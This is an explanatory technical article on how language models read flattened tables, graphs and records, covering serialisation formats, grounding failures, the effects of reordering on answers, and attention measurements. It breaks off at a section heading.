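# Grounding of language model answers in flattened tables, graphs and records

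## What flattening is and when an answer is grounded

A large language model is a program that predicts how a sequence of text continues, but much of what people want to ask it about is not text. Hospitals keep laboratory results in database tables, companies keep sales in spreadsheets, and encyclopaedic projects store facts in knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by named relations. Before a model can use this data, software has to convert it into one long string of characters. This conversion is called flattening, though papers also call it serialisation or linearisation.

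Models sometimes answer wrongly from flattened data even when the right answer is in the prompt, the text that a user or program gives the model. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines why models underuse facts already in their input. Part of the explanation may lie in the layout of the text and part inside the model. Studying either requires a clear idea of what flattening does to data and what counts as a failure.

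### One record, several ways to write it

For example, an invented patient has two blood tests on two dates. Doctors use creatinine, a waste product, to judge how well the kidneys work.

| Date | Potassium (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 9 March | 4.1 | 1.4 |

A person reads this in two directions, along a row for the date and up a column for the test. The layout on the page makes both easy. A model that receives text gets no layout. In Markdown, a light markup for plain text, the record looks like this:

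```
| Date | Potassium (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 9 March | 4.1 | 1.4 |
```

The flattened table still looks like a grid only because the screen starts a new line at each line break. For the model, a line break is just another character in the sequence. These characters preserve the row boundaries, but the column alignment is lost. Nothing next to 1.4 marks it as creatinine, so the only way to match them is to count separators (1.4 is the third item in its row, and creatinine is the third header). Each header also appears only once, so the distance from header to value grows with every row. That distance is trivial with two rows but reaches thousands of characters with a year of daily tests.

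A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object. Li and colleagues give their model film facts in this form ("Conspiracy release_year 2001"), and they convert tables by taking the row's entity as subject and the column header as relation:

```
2_March potassium_mmol/L 5.9
2_March creatinine_mg/dL 1.0
9_March potassium_mmol/L 4.1
9_March creatinine_mg/dL 1.4
```

Each value now appears beside its name and date, but the row is no longer a unit, because only the repeated label "2_March" links 5.9 to 1.0. Shuffling the lines loses no facts, but it can move two results from the same day far apart. A triple also has room for only three terms. If a second patient is added, "2_March" no longer identifies a single set of results, so whoever writes the triples has to invent an identifier for each set or lose track of whose potassium it was.

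JSON, a notation that web software uses to exchange data, keeps more:

```
[{"date": "2 March", "potassium_mmol_L": 5.9, "creatinine_mg_dL": 1.0},
 {"date": "9 March", "potassium_mmol_L": 4.1, "creatinine_mg_dL": 1.4}]
```

In JSON, braces mark the rows and a name precedes each value. Repeating every name in every row makes the text longer. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) contrasts JSON in this respect with Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language, and suggests that the repeated names save a model from referring back to a distant header.

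A table can also be written column by column. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) wrote the same tables by row and by column. In column order, the record has a line "Column Potassium: 5.9 4.1", which keeps the readings of one test together after its name, but matching a reading to its date now requires counting positions. Ma and colleagues use the term relational locality for the way a text order keeps one relation close together and leaves the other to positional alignment. The choice of order also affects accuracy.

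Flattening also adds an order to a table's columns, whether or not that order means anything. *Language Modeling on Tabular Data*, a survey by Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2024), points out that rearranging a table's columns does not change the table. Some systems shuffle the columns so that a model does not learn from their arbitrary order. The survey also covers another kind of flattening, in which software turns each row into sentences, such as "On 2 March potassium was 5.9 mmol/L".

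All the forms above preserve the content of the small record, but they differ in how much work it takes to recover a link. Richer tables can lose content when they are flattened. *LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) breaks table structure into six features, from a bare grid up to several tables combined in one, and checks which formats can express each. Ordinary Markdown and CSV (values separated by commas) have no syntax for merged cells or nested headers. HTML, the markup of web pages, and LaTeX do, but they make the text much longer. If the laboratory had printed a heading "Blood chemistry" across both test columns, in Markdown it would appear over one column with a blank over the other, and even careful counting would not show that it covered both.

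### Grounded, correct and faithful

An answer is grounded when every claim in it appears in the supplied data or follows from it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to P" in front of a sentence, where P is the source, and asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. "According to the record, potassium was 5.9 mmol/L on 2 March" passes if the record contains that value for that date. P can be a paragraph or part of a knowledge graph, and they tried the test on descriptions of tables.

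Whether a record implies a statement is not always clear. "Creatinine rose by 0.4 mg/dL" is grounded because the reader can check it by subtraction. "Potassium was too high on 2 March" is harder to judge because the record contains no normal range, so the reader has to supply one. Rashkin and colleagues give a similar example in which a source lists film running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Checking it takes addition and the background knowledge that those films make up the trilogy. They class such cases as difficult to assess. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over passages, uses a stricter rule that allows inferences only if the passage contains all the information needed to verify them. By that rule, "too high" is not grounded. The stricter rule seems better for medical records, since a doctor can check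 a number against the record but not a threshold that nobody wrote down.

A grounded answer can be wrong. If the laboratory measured 3.9 but a clerk typed 5.9, the answer "5.9" is grounded and the correct answer, "3.9", is not. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test. The survey *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise separates grounding in a user's own knowledge base from factuality, or agreement with common world knowledge.

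Users do not always want the grounded answer. In one condition of *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), the prompt marks verified errors in the table and includes instructions to repair them where the table supports a replacement and otherwise to exclude the row, so copying the literal value would be a mistake. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts an answer as "misgrounded" if it rests on an inapplicable source, even where a computer scientist would call it grounded. The narrow sense of "grounded" is more useful for studying how models read, because it does not count an error already in the data as the model's error.

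A model can also misread or overlook parts of a table and still give the correct final answer. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 search the full responses of nine other models for table content that they had miscited or left out. The judge was given the reference answers, and a manual check put its accuracy at about 93%. On questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, made such an error in 14% of its responses, and 47% of these flawed responses still ended in the right answer. The error rate ranged from 6% for gpt-oss-20b to 46% for Llama 4 Scout.

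A citation can support an answer even if the model didn't use the cited source to produce it. If a model answers "4.1 mmol/L on 9 March" and correctly cites the second row of the record, it could still have produced the value without using the row and added the citation afterwards, because 4.1 is an ordinary potassium level. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Anyone can check support by reading the document, but checking causation takes an experiment on the model. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. That experiment used retrieved documents, so the figure does not carry over to laboratory records, but the distinction between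 support and causation does.

Terms vary between papers. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source triples, which is close to groundedness. Li and colleagues call any answer that overlaps too little with the reference answer a "hallucination", though the word ought to mean output that the supplied data does not support.

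### Five kinds of failure

In the table below, "parametric memory" means what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, as opposed to what is in the prompt.

| Failure | Output about the invented patient | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A value that is not there | "Sodium was 138 mmol/L on 2 March." | The record has no sodium test. |
| Misbinding | "Potassium was 4.1 mmol/L on 2 March." | 4.1 belongs to 9 March. |
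| Replacement by parametric memory | "Potassium was 4.0 mmol/L on 2 March." | A typical value from training has displaced 5.9. |
| Wrong calculation | "Creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.4, or 14%." | Both readings are right, but the rise is 40%. |
| Omission | Asked for every potassium reading: "4.1 mmol/L on 9 March." | The reading of 5.9 is missing. |

The most obvious check, searching the record for "4.1", does not catch misbinding, because the value is there. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reports a manual review of 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, including one in which the model was asked for the area of one type of hotel room and gave the area of another. Layout influences whether the error is in the row or the column. Ma and colleagues traced wrong answers back to their cells and found that models tended to choose the right row but the wrong column when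 the text was written by rows, and the right column but the wrong row when it was written by columns.

The sodium value and the potassium of 4.0 look alike to a reader, since neither is in the record. "Replacement by parametric memory" is a claim about cause, which the output alone rarely proves. Occasionally the output comes close, as when Kochelka and colleagues gave models triples with altered facts and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year of the Battle of White Mountain, where the data had 2013. Such cases were rare in their data, where altering the facts lowered the average faithfulness score across nine open models by about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

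Yang and colleagues distinguish misreading cells from making a reasoning mistake after reading them correctly, such as a wrong calculation. The distinction matters in practice because a calculator would fix the 14% but not the misplaced 4.1.

A grounded answer can still omit information the reader needs. "4.1 mmol/L on 9 March" is grounded, but it would mislead a doctor who had asked for everything. To call the omission a failure, someone has to decide what the question required. Yang and colleagues count a missing value as a failure if the task needed it. The annotation rules in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) ignore omissions, but they separate text that contradicts the data from text that cannot be confirmed or refuted using the data. An older scheme, in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*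 (2020), sorts mistakes mostly by the kind of word at fault, so it would label both the 4.1 and the 4.0 "incorrect number". Error rates from studies with such different rules are not comparable.

### Inside the model

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers; "5.9" may take up several. For each token position it holds a vector, the hidden state, and revises that vector layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the revision as a sum:

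$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to assign a probability to each possible next token.

Attention is how information moves between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For position $i$, a head computes a raw score $e_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ that it can read, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

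$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(e_{i,j})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{i,k})}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. Suppose a model is answering the question about potassium on 2 March, and one head, looking at just three values, gives 5.9 a score of 2, 4.1 a score of 1 and 1.0 a score of 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head blends information from those positions in those proportions, so about a quarter of what it passes on comes from the wrong date. This may not harm the answer, because the rest of the model may correct for it. Li and colleagues, who build a measure from attention weights, accept that such weights do not faithfully explain a model's decisions.

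Attention heads read only the current position and earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The state at "5.9" can therefore include information from the earlier header "Potassium", but not the other way around. If the question comes after the table, the model processes every cell without information from the question.

The feed-forward layer transforms each position separately. These layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and many researchers regard them as the main store of parametric memory.

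Watching weights and states shows what accompanies an error. To test for a cause, researchers use activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Causal tracing and interchange intervention are other names for it. On the invented record it would take three runs:

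1. The model reads the record and answers "5.9" for potassium on 2 March. The researcher saves its hidden states.
2. The model reads a copy in which that one value is 4.7, and answers "4.7".
3. The model reads the copy again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, at one layer and one position, with the state saved from the original record.

If the answer now moves towards 5.9, the patched state was enough to carry the value. *PatchLens* (2026) takes an unchanged answer to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because other states may hold copies of the value that the patch didn't replace. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

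### Why researchers supply the answer

Working systems usually search a database first and pass the results to the model. If the search returns only the row for 9 March, no model can read 5.9 from it, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model can read the data. Li and colleagues ruled out search failures by giving Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, the facts it needed to answer 5,000 questions about films. For each question, the model received 20 triples, which included the path from the question to the right answer and neighbouring facts. This test is less realistic than a working system because nobody can build such a prompt without already knowing the answer, and a live search may return more irrelevant facts.

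A right answer still need not have come from the triples, because the model may have learned in training when *Conspiracy* came out. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) rules this out by using false premises. If the prompt implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that answers "Rome" must have used the prompt. The invented patient partly rules it out too. No model has seen this patient in training, so one that answers 5.9 has almost certainly read it from the record. An answer of 4.1 would be weaker evidence, because it is a reasonable guess for any patient.

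## How format and order change answers on tables and graphs

A model that answered only from the facts in a table would give the same answer however the table was written. Researchers test whether models do this by keeping the facts and the question fixed and changing only the text. In recent experiments, switching between Markdown, HTML and CSV had little effect on a large model's average score, while shuffling a table's columns had a larger effect. For graphs, the effect of changing the text depended on the question.

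### Markdown, HTML and other formats

Kim and colleagues wrote 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats and put 4,356 questions about them to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average accuracy was 0.808 with CSV, 0.810 with Markdown, 0.812 with HTML and 0.813 with LTEM, their own extension of Markdown that marks merged cells. Accuracy was lower with LaTeX, at 0.777, but Qwen3-235B alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between LaTeX and LTEM. CSV used by far the fewest tokens, at 149 per table compared with 392 for HTML.

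An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference almost exactly. When only the numbers were compared, every format scored between 0.93 and 0.95, so many of the apparent errors were probably differences of notation. Kim and colleagues also kept a question only if two small models both gave the reference answer, which could have removed some of the questions on which format matters most.

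Nearly equal averages can hide changes in individual answers. Over three runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right with LTEM but wrong with LaTeX 275 times, and the reverse happened 253 times. These cases make up about 4% of the paired answers but almost cancel out in the averages. Some of these answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same, because the models ran at their default temperature, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token.

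Format matters more when the question is about the table's layout. *TableEval* (2025) gave three models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same tables in LaTeX, HTML and Markdown. Scores were about two points higher with HTML and LaTeX than with Markdown, and most of the gain came from questions about table structure. HTML roughly doubled the score on detecting merged cells. Kim and colleagues may have found so little difference between formats because they told their question writer not to mention headers, merged cells, rows or columns.

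The best format depends on the model. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications, most models did best with HTML, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested eleven agents, which are models that search a collection of documents before they answer. Seven answered correctly more often with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. Both papers suggest that differences in training data may explain this. The format could also affect an agent's search, so the *OfficeQA Pro* results may not depend only on how well the models read tables.

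The effect of a format also depends on the type of question. *TABQAWORLD* found that JSON's repeated column names made models better at looking up single cells but worse at calculations that go through several rows in order, because the extra text pushes those rows further apart.

Early work found larger effects. In *Table Meets LLM* (2024), Sui and colleagues saw performance fall by up to 20% when they removed the marks that separate parts of the input or changed the order of those parts, according to the survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025). Format seems to matter less as models have improved, a view also expressed in *MMTU* (2025), a broad benchmark of table tasks. In a small example of this trend from *TeleTables*, giving Llama-3.1-8B each table in both JSON and Markdown raised its accuracy by 5.2 points, but doing the same for larger models had almost no effect.

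### Shuffled rows and columns

Changing the format usually leaves the rows and columns in their original order. Shuffling them tests something else. If $T$ is a table, a shuffled version is

$$T' = P_r\,T\,P_c$$

where $P_r$ rearranges the rows, always leaving the header row on top, and $P_c$ rearranges the columns. Each value keeps its row and its header, so for most questions the right answer stays the same.

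Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, ran this test on ten open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. They used three datasets with tables of about 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns: WTQ (Wikipedia tables), TATQA (financial reports) and FeTaQA (questions that call for a free-form answer). They removed questions that depend on order, such as those about "the last row". Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer, without seeing the table. On 500 examples, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings. The figures below are averages of these scores, not accuracy rates.

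| Dataset | Model | Original order | Random shuffle | Rows reversed | Columns reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| WTQ | Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| WTQ | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| TATQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| TATQA | Gemini 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TATQA | GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
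| FeTaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| FeTaQA | Gemini 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| FeTaQA | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Reversing the columns did more damage than reversing the rows in every line of the table. *MMTU* also reports a steeper decline from shuffled columns. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves its text intact. A second reason may be that the first column usually names the row ("State of Origin series", "Net revenue"), and reversal puts that name last. Since the model can attend only to earlier text, it then processes each value before the name of the row that value belongs to.

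Part of the loss on financial tables may come from information the shuffle destroys rather than from a weakness in the model. Such tables often group their rows under headings like "Current assets", and a random shuffle separates the headings from their rows. Dong and colleagues screened the questions for dependence on order, but a table's meaning can depend on order even if the question does not. This might help explain why a random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.28 on TATQA and only 0.04 on FeTaQA.

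A random shuffle measures the typical effect of order. To find the worst case, Dong and colleagues built an attack for open models, where they had access to the internal calculations:

1. They replaced the exact rearrangement with a "soft" one, a weighted blend of many orders, because a blend can change gradually.
2. They adjusted the weights over 20 steps, each time in the direction that made the right answer less probable.
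3. They added a penalty that pushed the blend towards a single order.
4. They took the real order nearest to the result and gave the model that table.

On WTQ, the attack lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score to 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a random shuffle. Ordinary users will rarely encounter such an order by accident, so the attack is better evidence that bad orders exist than of how often they do harm.

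### One question in two orders

Dong and colleagues show an example of one of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table lists nine Australian sports competitions, and the question is which had the largest average match attendance. The facts and the two row orders were as follows.

| Competition | Average attendance | Row in first prompt | Row in second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-League | 12,707 | 1 | 8 |
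| Australian Football League | 33,484 | 2 | 3 |
| Big Bash League | 17,750 | 3 | 5 |
| National Basketball League | 4,031 | 4 | 4 |
| National Rugby League | 16,643 | 5 | 1 |
| Super Rugby | 19,348 | 6 | 7 |
| Rugby Championship | 44,511 | 7 | 9 |
| State of Origin series | 62,202 | 8 | 6 |
| Women's National Basketball League | (blank) | 9 | 2 |

The attack also swapped the last two columns. In the first prompt, the header and the row with the answer looked like this:

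```
Competition | Total spectatorship | Average match attendance | Year
State of Origin series | 186,607 | 62,202 | 2011
```

In the second they looked like this:

```
Competition | Total spectatorship | Year | Average match attendance
State of Origin series | 186,607 | 2011 | 62,202
```

With the first prompt, the model named the State of Origin series and its figure of 62,202. With the second, it began to copy out the table, turned commas into decimal points and misspelt several names. It then gave the maximum as 62 and named no competition. The judge scored the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.1.

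Both prompts contain the same facts, so if the order caused the change, the model's answer depends on something besides the facts. One pair of answers cannot establish that the order was the cause, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. A careful test therefore either sets the temperature to zero or repeats each prompt many times. The pair also does not show what went wrong. The 62 looks like a remnant of the right number, so the model may well have found the right cell and then miscopied the number. A lower score after shuffling can therefore include copying errors as well as misread cells.

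An answer that stays the same after a table is shuffled doesn't prove that the model reads the table reliably. The model may have learned in training that State of Origin matches draw big crowds, and could then answer without the table. Its answer might also change under an order that nobody tried, since nine rows and four columns can be arranged in 9! × 4!, or about 8.7 million, ways. The answer may also be wrong in every order. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) measures robustness as the share of answers that stay the same after a shuffle, so a model that ignored the table and always answered "the A-League" would get a perfect score. This measure is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

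### Hierarchical headers and table size

Tables with merged cells and nested headers are harder in every format. In the Markdown versions of Kim and colleagues' tables, accuracy was 0.845 with simple headers, 0.787 with merged cells, and 0.735 with both merged cells and nested headers. LTEM marks where each merged cell ends, but this did little to help the model answer questions about the contents, with accuracies of 0.847, 0.791 and 0.737.

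The same models did far worse on 515 real tables from HiTab, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia and statistical reports. Accuracy ranged from 0.266 with CSV to 0.295 with HTML. LaTeX ranked last on the synthetic tables but second here, so results on synthetic tables are a poor basis for choosing a format for real reports. Even when numbers were compared more loosely, accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.53, so notation cannot explain all of the failures.

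Size is harder to isolate because complicated tables also tend to be bigger. Kim and colleagues' tables averaged 5.6 rows with simple headers and 8.8 with nested headers, so either the headers or the extra rows could explain the drop in accuracy. But their tables with stacked sections averaged 12.7 rows, and accuracy on those in Markdown was still 0.858, so the number of rows is probably not the main problem at this scale. None of these groups averaged more than 16 rows, which is small for a table in a company database.

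In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, Vajda (2026) modified a small language model's attention to account for which nodes are connected and to ignore their order, then tested whether the model could retrieve particular facts hidden in a large graph. Its accuracy stayed level from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the accuracy of a model with identical training that read the graph as flat text collapsed. The flat layout is therefore a likely cause of the collapse. However, Vajda's main experiments use a model with one billion parameters, and a large commercial model may stay accurate on longer inputs. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* points out that very large tables may not fit in the prompt, in which case software cuts off part of the data.

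### Graphs as lists, matrices and paths

Here is one small graph with four nodes and three connections, called edges, written in three ways:

```
Edge list:         (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4)
Adjacency list:    1: 2, 3    2: 1, 4    3: 1    4: 2
Adjacency matrix:  0 1 1 0 / 1 0 0 1 / 1 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 0
```

The edge list contains each connection once. The adjacency list gives the neighbours of each node, and the matrix has a 1 wherever two nodes are connected. All three contain the same information, but they suit different tasks. For example, it is easiest to count edges in the edge list and to find the neighbours of node 2 in the adjacency list.

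*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) compared these forms on 49 kinds of graph problem, with 100 graphs each. It tested six open models: Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, two G1 models, which are versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training on graph problems, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters. All ran at temperature zero, so chance could not account for a changed answer. The matrix often lowered performance considerably, perhaps because its length grows with the square of the number of nodes. Shuffling an edge list also hurt, most of all in the G1 models. A sorted edge list keeps many of a node's neighbours together, but after a shuffle the model has to search the whole list for them. Shuffling an adjacency list did less harm, since each node's neighbours stay in one place.

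The G1 models also show how a model can learn the layout of its training data instead of the task. In one problem, the model has to divide the nodes into two groups and find the best pairing between them. In the original benchmark, the first group is always nodes 1 to some number $x$, and the second group is the rest. When Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes, which doesn't change the graph, the models could no longer rely on this numbering to find the groups, and performance dropped.

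Herbst and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found order matters for problems of this kind. Fatemi and colleagues (2023) examined Google's PaLM models. Ge and colleagues (2025) found that listing a graph's edges in breadth-first or depth-first order worked better than listing them in random order. Breadth-first order, which lists all the near neighbours before moving outwards, worked better for local questions. Depth-first order, which follows one branch to its end before starting another, worked better for questions about the whole graph.

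With knowledge graphs, however, order made little difference. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared prompts that kept the triples leading from the question to the answer together with prompts that scattered them among the other triples. Across 3,000 trials with six models and 125 questions, the difference in F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.006. Order also made no measurable difference in a further 3,000 trials, which included prompts of 200 triples. These results probably differ from those of Herbst and colleagues because the questions were different. A model must take in every line to count a graph's edges, but it needs only one or a few triples to find out when a film came out, and attention can reach those anywhere in the prompt.

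Older and smaller models seem to be more sensitive to format and order. *A Systematic Exploration of Knowledge Graph Alignment with Large Language Models* (Tian, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 formats, 13 orders and 14 ways of punctuating a triple on 15 models, from OPT-125M to GPT-4o. No order was best for all models. The best and worst punctuation differed by 10.7 points in average score. Plain lists of triples scored best among the formats, ahead of lists of paths and ordinary sentences. The comparison with sentences was unfair, because the program that wrote them left out some facts and invented others. The lists of paths may also have omitted triples that lay on no path, so only part of this study holds the facts fixed.

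Comparisons also have to use the same questions in every condition. In another experiment in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, prompts that contained only the triples on the path to the answer scored 0.591, while prompts of 25 triples scored 0.737. The experiment did not match the questions across conditions, and the gap came from which questions were in each group rather than from any benefit of irrelevant facts.

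### Stronger models, reasoning and database queries

Whether stronger models are less sensitive to order depends on the measure. On WTQ, a random shuffle lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.14 and that of GPT-4o, the stronger model, by 0.17. As a share of the original score, however, GPT-4o lost 18% and Qwen2.5-14B lost 30%. On TATQA, the shares were 29% and 36%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are no longer current, and repeating this test on models from 2026 would be more useful than another comparison of HTML and Markdown.

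The improvement is clearer on graph problems. Herbst and colleagues wrote the same edge lists in four notations, including JSON and program code, and measured how much accuracy varied. The average standard deviation was 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.4 for gpt-oss-20B and 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B. The largest model scored 88% with three of the notations and lower with the fourth, a format from the programming library PyG.

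The gpt-oss models also reason at length before they answer, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of reasoning from that of size. Reasoning did not protect the smaller models in Dong and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on a larger model's written reasoning, fell from 0.24 to 0.15 on WTQ after a random shuffle. That is a slightly larger proportional drop than that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Written reasoning can also introduce errors, as when Llama miscopied the attendance table.

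Another way round the problem is to have the model write a database query and let the database find the value. For the invented patient, the query might be:

```
SELECT creatinine_mg_dL FROM results WHERE date = '9 March'
```

The database looks up the column and the date by name, so it returns 1.4 regardless of row and column order. It would do the same for a table with a million rows, which no model could read in one prompt. For lookups and sums in a plain table, order therefore no longer affects the step that finds the value.

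The model still has to choose the right column from a list of names, and that list is also ordered text. If it picks potassium by mistake, the database will return the wrong test. A table with merged cells or nested headers must be converted into plain columns before it can be queried, and the conversion can lose the same structure that Markdown loses. The model must also read the query result, the stage at which a model confused two types of hotel room in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* None of the experiments above compared querying a table with reading it as text on the same questions, so they don't show how much querying would reduce the loss from shuffling.

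## Where attention goes when a model reads a table

Shuffling a table and comparing the answers can show that a model misreads it, but not where the error occurs. If a model wrongly gives 4.1 as the potassium on 2 March, it may have attended to the row for 9 March, or it may have attended to the right cell and made the error later. To tell these cases apart, researchers record the model's attention weights as it answers.

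In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Eight were general-purpose models, five had extra training on tables, and three were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 items drawn equally from WTQ, HiTab, AIT-QA (questions about airline tables) and TabFact (statements to confirm or refute from a table).

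Every prompt contained a system prompt with general instructions, then the table, then the question. Because the question came last, the model could pick out the relevant cells only at positions after the table. Wang and colleagues measured attention from generated tokens, so their results show what a model draws on while it writes. They do not cover the earlier processing of the table, when a cell may take in information from its header.

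### Measuring attention to a table

The *segment attention ratio* is the share of attention that each part of the prompt receives. For layer $l$ and segment $S$ it is

$$D^{l}(S)=\frac{1}{|G|\,M}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in S}\hat\alpha^{\,l,m}_{i,j}$$

where $G$ is the set of generated tokens and $M$ the number of attention heads. The weights $\hat\alpha$ are attention weights rescaled so that those on the three parts of the prompt add up to one. The rescaling leaves out any attention to the text the model has already written.

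*Table attention entropy* measures how widely attention spreads within the table:

$$E^{l}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in T}p^{l}_{i}(j)\,\log p^{l}_{i}(j)$$

Here $T$ is the set of table tokens, and $p^{l}_{i}(j)$ is the fraction of the table's attention that token $j$ receives, pooled across heads. Entropy is zero if one token receives all the attention and highest if all tokens receive equal shares. The weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier potassium example give an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights. The entropy would still be 0.83 if the 0.67 had gone to the wrong date, so attention can have low entropy and still be concentrated on the wrong token.

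The remaining measure, *attention contribution*, takes account of what a head copies as well as how much weight it gives:

$$C^{l}(S)=\frac{1}{|G|\,M}\sum_{i\in G}\left\lVert\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha^{l,m}_{i,j}\,h^{l-1}_{j}\,W^{l,m}\right\rVert$$

The matrix $W^{l,m}$ turns the hidden state $h^{l-1}_j$ into the vector that head $m$ passes on, and the double bars stand for the length of the summed vector. Suppose a head gives the first token of the prompt a weight of 0.6 and the cell containing 5.9 a weight of 0.2. If the first token's vector has a length of 0.1 and the cell's vector a length of 3, they contribute 0.06 and 0.6, so the cell contributes ten times as much with a third of the attention.

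### From the whole table to a few cells

In the earliest layers, attention covers the table broadly. Its entropy falls to a minimum in the middle layers, then rises again towards the end. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by asking which nation won the most gold medals in a medal table for figure skating at the Asian Winter Games. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, attention concentrated on the cell "China" and the header "Gold", which are needed to answer the question. The table's contribution kept growing through the later layers and peaked near the end.

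Wang and colleagues interpret this as three phases: early layers scan the table, middle layers focus on the relevant cells, and late layers amplify the content of those cells. The narrow focus extended over more layers in larger models. The mixture-of-experts models fit this description less well because their attention first covered some of the cells, then spread over the whole table, and then narrowed.

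Narrower attention did not reliably go with higher accuracy when the format changed. Attention entropy was clearly higher for HTML than for Markdown, probably because HTML's tags give attention more tokens to spread over. Wang and colleagues tested five models on both formats. When the models answered directly, the format changed each one's accuracy by about two points or less. When they wrote out their reasoning first, Llama-3.1-8B did four points better with Markdown, but the gap for the other four was again about two points or less. These mostly small differences agree with Kim and colleagues' findings, and they make entropy a poor basis for comparing layouts.

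Wang and colleagues found that asking a model to reason in writing before it answers raised its attention to the table in the middle and late layers. It also raised accuracy in most cases, for example from 62.2% to 67.2% for Qwen2.5-7B with Markdown. They mark every such gain as statistically significant, including one of 0.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B with HTML, where the margins of error are about two points. When they counted only the tokens of the final answer, attention to the table in those layers was slightly lower than without written reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning text already contains the relevant values by then, so the model can draw on it instead of the table. If so, a value miscopied early in the reasoning could reach the answer with little further attention to the table, and checking attention at the answer alone would not reveal the mistake.

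### Attention sinks

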